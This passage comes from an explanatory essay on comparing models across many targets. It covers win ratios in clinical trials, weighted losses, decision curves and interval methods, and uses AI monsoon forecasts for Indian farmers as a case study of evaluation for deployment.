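The treatment's apparent effects can also change over time. At two years, patients in TRILUMINATE's clip group had 0.19 hospital stays for heart failure a year, compared with 0.26 in the control group, according to AlphaGalileo's *Minimally Invasive Valve Repair Reduces Heart Failure Hospitalizations*. This level of the win ratio had earlier tended to favour the control group and now favoured the clip, although 60% of the control patients had received the clip by then. *Two-Year Outcomes of Transcatheter Edge-to-Edge Repair for Severe Tricuspid Regurgitation* (2025) reports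 that death rates remained similar, at 17.9% and 17.1%. Researchers can't remove the win ratio's dependence on follow-up time, but they can state that time with every win ratio and show results at more than one.

Like an AI model's win share, the win ratio ignores the size of each win or loss. Suppose every control patient survives 400 days, three-quarters of treated patients survive 401 days, and the rest survive 35. The win ratio is 3, but treated patients live about 90 days less on average.

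Researchers can require a minimum difference for a win, such as the five points in the earlier example. In EMPULSE, another trial of empagliflozin, setting this threshold anywhere from zero to 15 points on a symptom score had little effect on the p-value. A threshold excludes trivial differences but doesn't give large ones more weight. *A Continuous-Weighted Win Ratio for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2026) proposes replacing the all-or-nothing score with continuous weights.

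### Circular preferences

Thresholds can cause a different problem. One trial of a treatment for high blood pressure compared patients first on how far their blood pressure fell, with a threshold of 5 mmHg, and then on how little extra medication they needed.

| Patient | Fall in blood pressure | Extra drugs |
|---|---|---|
| P | 12 mmHg | 3 |
| Q | 8 mmHg | 2 |
| R | 4 mmHg | 1 |

P and Q have blood pressure results within 5 mmHg, so Q wins by needing fewer drugs. R beats Q in the same way. But P beats R because P's blood pressure result is 8 mmHg better. The comparisons form a circle, so they can't establish which patient did best. Unequal follow-up can also produce circles, because pairs are then compared over different periods.

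Pairwise comparisons can also rank treatments in a circle, even with one outcome, equal follow-up and no threshold. Suppose patients on drug A are equally likely to survive for 2, 4 or 9 years, those on drug B for 1, 6 or 8, and those on drug C for 3, 5 or 7. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairs, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Each win ratio is 1.25, even though average survival is five years on every drug.

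A trial with two groups still shows which group wins more often. But if A beat B in one trial and B beat C in another, C could still beat A. The same kind of cycle can occur when benchmarks compare AI models by majority vote. Average survival can't produce such a cycle, which is a good reason to publish it as well.

### Ranking AI targets by gravity

Regulators and statisticians have largely accepted comparisons of this kind. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) notes that they appear in the US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on trials with multiple endpoints. Recent advice on reporting them is fairly consistent. Pocock and colleagues recommend showing wins, losses and ties at each level, and *Making censored pairs count* (2026) treats the results for each outcome as part of the clinical report rather than technical detail.

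An AI developer could adopt the same practice with little effort by grouping targets according to severity before the test and publishing the percentage won in each group. Annalise.ai has already done some of the sorting, since its product lists findings in order of clinical severity by default.

Evaluators could also apply the full method to individual cases. For each X-ray, they would compare the AI and the radiologist on critical findings first, and on lesser ones only if the two tied. This comparison has an advantage over a clinical trial because the AI and the radiologist can read the same X-ray. A trial usually has to compare different people, which can mislead. Suppose three patients would live for 1, 2 and 3 years without a drug and for 2, 3 and 0 years with it. The drug helps two of the three, but comparing every treated outcome with every untreated one gives three wins and four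 losses.

A single total would still be a poor summary. In the imaginary test below, the most serious level on which the two sides differ decides which side wins each of 1,000 X-rays.

| Level | AI better | Radiologist better | AI's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 10 | −0.6% |
| High | 60 | 50 | +1.0% |
| Standard | 300 | 140 | +16.0% |
| Total | 364 | 200 | +16.4% |

The AI's win ratio is 1.82, although it does worse on the critical findings. As in TRILUMINATE, the ranking helps only readers who can see the results for each level.

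The right ranking depends on the user. A lung cancer clinic might rank nodules first, while an emergency department might put pneumothorax first. Whoever chooses the order should fix it before seeing any results. In ATTRibute-CM, a trial of a drug for a rare heart disease, the researchers twice changed which outcomes to include while the trial was running. The win ratio was 1.8 when the outcomes included a blood marker and 1.5 when they included only deaths and hospital stays. For open-ended work, evaluators may have to grade how serious the errors are, as OpenAI did when it asked experts to rate GPT-5's losses on GDPval.

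The most serious level also needs the most data, because the most serious cases are usually the rarest. If a model caught all 49 cases of tension pneumothorax in a test set like Seah's, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss. Evaluators can reach such numbers by adding dangerous cases, as Seah's team did, but they then need ordinary patients to measure false alarms. In the English trial, expert reviewers confirmed only 11 of qXR's 458 pneumothorax alerts on the X-rays they checked, a problem that a test set full of collapsed lungs could not have revealed. The figure is inflated, though, because the reviewers checked X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist had disagreed about something.

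## Measures and reports that support a deployment decision

A hospital, weather service or company choosing a model needs to know who will act on the output, how much harm each kind of error will do them, and what they would use without the model, none of which a win share shows.

A model should be compared with what people would use without it. Radiologists using Annalise.ai's X-ray system were compared with radiologists working without the system. A farmer with no local forecast relies on experience of past years, so a useful model has to beat that experience, whether or not it also beats ECMWF. How much each target should count depends on who acts on the model's output and the consequences they face.

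### Weighted loss difference

If a user can put a price on errors, the natural summary is the weighted loss difference. For a model A and an opponent B,

D = w₁ × (B's loss − A's loss on target 1) + … + w_K × (B's loss − A's loss on target K)

Here "loss" is any measure of error, and each weight w is the harm done by one unit of loss. A positive D favours A.

An electricity company might lose $40,000 a day for each degree of error in tomorrow's city temperature, because it buys the wrong amount of power, and $5,000 for each metre per second of error in the wind at its turbines. If a new model cuts the average temperature error from 1.5°C to 1.4°C but raises the wind error from 2.0 to 2.3 metres per second, then

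D = 40,000 × 0.1 − 5,000 × 0.3 = $2,500 a day

The new model wins only one of two targets, but the company should switch to it unless each metre per second of wind error costs more than about $13,300.

The weights convert errors to dollars, so D can combine errors in degrees with errors in metres per second. D is also hard to pad with near-duplicate targets, because adding the temperature at a slightly different height changes D only if somebody loses money from errors at that height.

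The people harmed by errors, or an organisation that answers to them, should set the weights before seeing the results. A developer is a poor choice because it usually knows which targets its model wins. Where users differ, no single set of weights is right, and the developer can help most by publishing the losses on every target so that users can apply their own weights.

D assumes that harm grows in proportion to error, but often it doesn't. An error of two degrees matters a great deal to a road-gritting crew when the temperature is near freezing and hardly at all in July. In such cases it is better to work out the cost of the actions people take because of the forecast.

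### Relative economic value

Richardson (2000) did this for weather forecasts in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*. He considered a user who can pay a cost C to protect against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. For this user, the relative economic value of a forecast is

V = (cost without a forecast − cost with this forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

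Without a forecast, the user either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. Let a be the ratio C/L, s the frequency of the event, H the share of events that the system catches and F the share of uneventful days on which it gives a false alarm. Then

V = [min(a, s) − F(1 − s)a + Hs(1 − a) − s] / [min(a, s) − sa]

Suppose an event happens on 10% of days and causes a loss of $100 each time. System A catches 60% of events and gives a false alarm on 5% of days without one. System B catches 80% and gives a false alarm on 10% of days without one. Over 1,000 days, A gives 60 correct warnings and 45 false alarms, while B gives 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms.

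| Policy over 1,000 days | Total cost if protection costs $20 | Total cost if protection costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Always protect | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Follow A | $6,100 | $9,250 |
| Follow B | $5,400 | $10,500 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| **Value of A** | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| **Value of B** | 0.58 | −0.10 |

B is better for the first user, but the second user would do better to ignore it. The two systems are equally valuable when protection costs about 31% of the loss. If protection costs less than about 2% of the loss, the user does best by always protecting and needs neither system.

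A single value can therefore mislead as badly as a win share. Researchers often quote the highest value, which occurs when C/L equals the frequency of the event. The highest value here is 0.55 for A and 0.70 for B, so a reader who saw only those figures would choose B for everyone.

Forecasts that give probabilities avoid much of this problem, because each user can take protective action whenever the probability exceeds their own C/L. Almeida and colleagues measured the benefit when they turned Aardvark's single forecast into an ensemble. Ten days ahead, the ensemble average's RMSE was about 14% lower than the original forecast's. But for unusually high and low values of the weather variables, the highest economic value rose from 0.07 to 0.32. Looking only at RMSE would have badly underestimated the improvement for people who need to act on such events.

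Richardson's model is still a simplification, because it assumes that protection works completely and that the user cares only about the average cost. A family that could not survive one failed harvest has good reason to protect its crop more often than the formula implies.

### Decision curve analysis

Medicine has an almost identical measure. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, begin with the threshold probability p at which a doctor and patient would be undecided about treatment. A doctor who would order up to four unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 20%. If a model flags everyone whose risk is above p, and n is the number of patients, then

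net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Net benefit in decision curve analysis counts the correctly treated patients and subtracts the unnecessary treatments, each weighted by the odds at the threshold probability. It is a different measure from the win ratio's net benefit.

If systems A and B were tests for a disease that affects 10% of patients, A's net benefit would be 0.049 and B's would be 0.058 at a threshold of 20%. At a threshold of 50%, A's would be 0.015 and B's would be −0.010. Dividing these by the 10% prevalence gives the economic values in the table above. This relationship holds whenever the threshold is at least as high as the prevalence. At the 20% threshold, choosing B over A is as good as correctly treating about nine more patients in every 1,000 with no extra unnecessary treatments.

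A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside that of treating everyone and treating no one. The range should come from clinical judgement, because a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can show only the part of the curve where the model outperforms both alternatives.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions* and recommended that every report include the AUC, a plot comparing predicted risks with observed ones, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and the distribution of predicted risks among patients with and without the condition. Vickers co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent endorsement of his decision curve method, but the reasoning is sound. A model that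 doubled every patient's estimated risk would keep the same AUC, but at a 20% threshold it would recommend treating everyone with a true risk above 10%.

A decision curve averages over patients, so it can hide a group that the model harms. It also assumes that doctors follow the model, which they may not.

### Average margins with honest intervals

Developers of general-purpose models can't know every user's costs, so they need a general summary. The average margin is the obvious choice if they report it with a confidence interval.

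Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, describe how to calculate intervals for many targets at once. The evaluator randomly draws blocks of consecutive days from the test period, with replacement, until they add up to the length of that period, then recalculates every margin and repeats the process many times. Each block keeps consecutive days and all the targets together, so the resampling preserves the correlations between successive forecasts and between targets. This gives a band wide enough to contain all the true margins at once with, say, 90% confidence, and it replaces both of Geer's corrections.

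For 31 lead times, a simple version of the band extends about 2.9 standard errors either side of each estimate, while an interval for a single lead time extends about 1.6.

One of Pohle's examples compares two economic forecasting models. The newer model beat the older one at every horizon, by 15% at the shortest, so its win share was 100%. Allowing for correlation over time roughly doubled the width of the ordinary intervals, and the band covering all horizons together was considerably wider still. That band confirmed an improvement only up to the third quarter.

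In another example, the team compared ENS with a probabilistic version of Pangu-Weather on European temperatures in 2022. Pangu-Weather was significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead, but ENS was more accurate beyond 150 hours. A count over the 31 lead times would give Pangu-Weather more than half the wins and hide that its losses all come at the longest lead times.

In a medical test, the evaluator should resample patients and keep each patient's ratings together. To learn about doctors or hospitals in general, the evaluator should resample those instead.

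An interval covers only the kind of variation the evaluator resamples. Resampling weeks from 2022, for example, can't show how a model will perform in a year with a strong El Niño. The average can also be good even when the model fails in one region.

### Worst-stratum results and multilevel models

Reporting the worst stratum's result next to the average would expose such a failure. A claim like "better in every country, by at least 2%" is demanding but easy to understand.

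The worst of many noisy results usually understates the model's true performance. If a model is truly 5% better than its opponent in each of 20 regions, and each measured margin has a standard error of 5 points, the model will on average appear about 4% worse than its opponent in its worst region. Adding more regions increases this bias. SAFE's largest gaps between territories have the same problem. A developer can also improve a model's worst reported result by merging small strata into larger ones.

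Multilevel models deal with the noise by using information from related strata. The estimate for each stratum is a compromise between its own result and the overall average:

estimate = c × (stratum's margin) + (1 − c) × (average margin)

c = τ² / (τ² + e²)

Here e is the standard error of the stratum's margin and τ is the standard deviation of the true margins across strata. Suppose the model is 5% better on average, τ is 3 points, and the measured margin in one region with few stations is 6% worse, with a standard error of 5 points. Then c is 0.26, and the estimate for that region is about 2% better, with roughly a one in five chance that the model is really worse there. If the standard error were only 1 point, c would be 0.9 and the estimate would be 4.9% worse.

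The same method works for related targets, such as temperature at neighbouring heights or X-ray findings in the same organ. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that this method largely removes the need for separate corrections, because it pulls the extreme results that would otherwise be false positives closer to the rest.

A multilevel model can hide real failures because it pulls estimates towards the global average most strongly where data are scarcest. For example, an AI weather model might do badly on Pacific islands precisely because they have few observations. The evaluator can reduce this problem by including the density of observations in the multilevel model, and should publish the raw results as well.

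### A summary score based on ranks

Weather centres have also tried to improve on the scorecard with a single number. Hoffman, Boukabara and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *An Empirical Cumulative Density Function Approach to Defining Summary NWP Forecast Assessment Metrics*. For each target, the evaluator ranks the scores of all the systems on all the test dates together, then converts each rank to a number between 0 and 1, with 1 the best. A system's final score is the average of its numbers over dates and targets. Equally good systems would each average about 0.5.

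A pooled ranking treats small wins more sensibly than a win share does. Suppose A's errors on four days are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B's are 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1. A wins every day, so its win share is 100%. But when all eight errors are ranked together, A takes first, third, fifth and seventh place, and the average scores are 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B.

Ranks still discard the size of large errors. If B's last error were 40 instead of 4.1, neither score would change. The scores also depend on which systems are in the pool, as HELM's mean win rates do. Averaging equally over targets gives full weight to each target, even when some are nearly identical. The method suits a weather centre that is testing changes to its own system, but a user can't tell from it whether the changes matter.

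### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon rains would start. The researchers who helped choose the models started from the decision farmers had to make, so the programme is a useful example of how to evaluate a model for deployment.

Farmers who depend on rain want to sow soon after the monsoon arrives, but a long dry spell can follow an early burst of rain. Arun Shanker, a plant scientist quoted in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, says the consequences of a false start include dead seedlings, the cost of sowing again and lost time.

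*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) adapts a definition of local monsoon onset from agricultural research. Onset is the start of the first five-day wet spell with at least the rainfall typical of such spells in that place, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Checking for the dry spell would require forecasts to run a month beyond the onset date, so the benchmark replaces this condition with one based on the usual date the monsoon reaches Kerala, in India's far south.

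One study tested six AI models and ECMWF's physical model against rain-gauge measurements, with the historical average onset date as the baseline. It measured the average error in days, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. It started forecasts twice a week from May onwards, whereas tests of extreme events often start them a few days before a known event, which gives a model little chance to raise a false alarm.

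Most of the models beat the average date at lead times of up to 15 days in 2019–2024, with errors about two days smaller in the core monsoon zone across central India. At 16 to 30 days, most did no better than the average date. No model was best on every measure and in every region. Since onset happens once a year, 2019–2024 provides only six cases per location, so the team also ran the openly available models on 1965–1978, before their training data begin.

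Masiwal and colleagues chose ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a physical model with neural networks. Their reasons for rejecting the others were partly practical:

- GraphCast lacked skill several weeks ahead. At 16 to 30 days, its average error and false-alarm rate were worse than the baseline's in every test period. Its developers had tested it only up to ten days ahead.
- FuXi sometimes predicted no onset at all in a whole summer.
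- The team could not run FuXi-S2S, a longer-range version of FuXi, in real time.
- GenCast did very well, but it needed about 100 times as much computing as the other AI models, so the team could not test it on enough years.

*Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, simplifies this to say that AIFS and NeuralGCM "best predicted the monsoon". But according to the paper, the sample is too small for a definitive ranking. ECMWF's physical model also did well, with a better Brier score than NeuralGCM over lead times of 1 to 30 days. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that AI forecasts can be useful to these farmers, but not that they are better than forecasts from physical models.

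### A baseline that knows whether it has rained

The average onset date is a weak baseline once the season is under way. A farmer who has seen no steady rain by late June knows that onset is still to come, even if the usual date has passed.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a baseline that takes this into account. It starts with the historical distribution of onset dates and removes those that have already passed:

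P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset so far)

In one region, the unadjusted history gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June. If onset hasn't happened by 26 June, the new baseline gives a 42% chance for that week, which implies that only about a fifth of onsets there come after that date.

NeuralGCM's raw probabilities did worse than this baseline. Even after the team corrected the model's overconfidence, the baseline beat it on some measures at longer lead times. Aitken and colleagues concluded that forecasts from the AI models alone were not good enough to send to farmers more than a week ahead, because some farmers might trust a forecast that was worse than their own judgement.

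A statistical model solved the problem by combining the baseline with rainfall forecasts from both AI models, giving each source more influence where it is more informative. In tests on 2000–2024, the combined forecast for the coming week had a Brier score about 15% better than the new baseline's and 25% better than the unadjusted history's. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted four weeks, or three in the 1965–1978 data.

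These figures may slightly overstate the AI models' performance. Many of the test years overlap with the models' training data, and the team chose the locations partly because the models did well there. Aitken and colleagues discuss the overlap and other possible sources of bias, and expect the effects to be small.

The messages gave probabilities instead of telling farmers when to plant. A 30% chance of a false start may be too risky for a family that lives off its crops but acceptable to one with a salary. The cost–loss argument applies here too, except that the forecaster doesn't know any individual farmer's costs.

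### Results in 2025 and use since then

The 2025 season was a severe test because the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. AIFS and NeuralGCM forecasts started on 20 May predicted both the early rain and the dry period. The combined forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than the unadjusted history's, mostly because the history was unusually inaccurate that year. The combined forecast was about as accurate as in a typical year.

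The 2025 forecasts also provide less evidence than their reach of 38 million farmers might suggest. They covered 28 grid cells, each roughly 200 km across, and in seven of them the rains began before the first message went out. The other 21 cells all experienced the same monsoon, so they provide far fewer than 21 independent tests.

Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026) reports that 31–52% of farmers surveyed in two states changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. Aitken and colleagues argue that such changes are a better test of the forecasts than harvests are. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed, which yields less if the rain comes. But this test works only if farmers understand the forecast, since someone who misread it might also change plans. The survey is encouraging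 evidence that farmers used the forecasts, but it doesn't measure how much they gained.

The India Meteorological Department launched its own system, which combines AI with physical models, in May 2026. According to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026), it covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) and issues probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* reports that farmers in Telangana can receive AI monsoon forecasts from the department and its partners on WhatsApp, as text, voice notes or images.

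The minister who launched the system gave its error as about four days. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the lead time and the error a sensible guess would have had. The 2026 season should be another demanding test, because rainfall in central India was 49% below average up to 15 June, according to S&P Global.

The University of Chicago researchers are also working with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria. Few countries have rainfall records as long as India's, but when Aitken's team gave the baseline fewer years of data, the combined forecast lost little of its skill.

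### A short reporting standard

A developer who wants a comparison to support decisions like these could follow seven rules:

1. List all the targets, the opponent and the rule for a win before running the test. Name the opponent's exact version, because, as Nath and colleagues note, ECMWF upgraded its ensemble several times during their test years.
2. Put the high-stakes targets first. For rare events, give misses and false alarms separately, along with a score that covers all days, such as the threshold-weighted CRPS.
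3. Give the margin on every target, with an interval that comes from resampling whole time periods or patients.
4. Next to any win share, state how often chance would produce one as high, given the correlations between targets.
5. Report results by stratum, with the sample size of each.
6. Show every loss, including losses on tests that didn't fit in the main table.
7. Use reference data that neither side produced or trained on. If none exist, use at least two references and show both sets of results.

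Most of this would fit in a spreadsheet published with the announcement, and developers already have many of the numbers. The main expense is independent reference data, because somebody has to maintain rain gauges or pay specialists to read X-rays. These data are often scarcest in the places that need them most.

Evaluators who fix the targets in advance can't foresee every way a model might fail, so they should be free to add targets later as long as they label them as additions. Choosing targets also takes time, and a language model can lose the lead on a benchmark within weeks. Reusing one list for every release would save time, but developers would gradually learn to train for it.

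The most serious objection to weighting targets is that when two models each win at least one target, whoever chooses the weights can put either model ahead, even using only positive weights. The win ratio avoids numerical weights by ranking targets by gravity, but someone still has to choose the order.

Counting every target equally doesn't avoid the problem either. On GraphCast's scorecard, it gave wind 41% of the total weight and temperature 2 metres above the ground 1.4%, which probably no user would have chosen. If a report states its weights, critics can at least dispute specific numbers.

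Developers can also report the range of weights over which their conclusion holds. If a model stays ahead whether a heatwave error counts twice or 20 times as much as an ordinary one, users don't need to agree on an exact weight. If the other model takes the lead once heatwave errors count three times as much, a city planning its heat warnings should probably choose that model.
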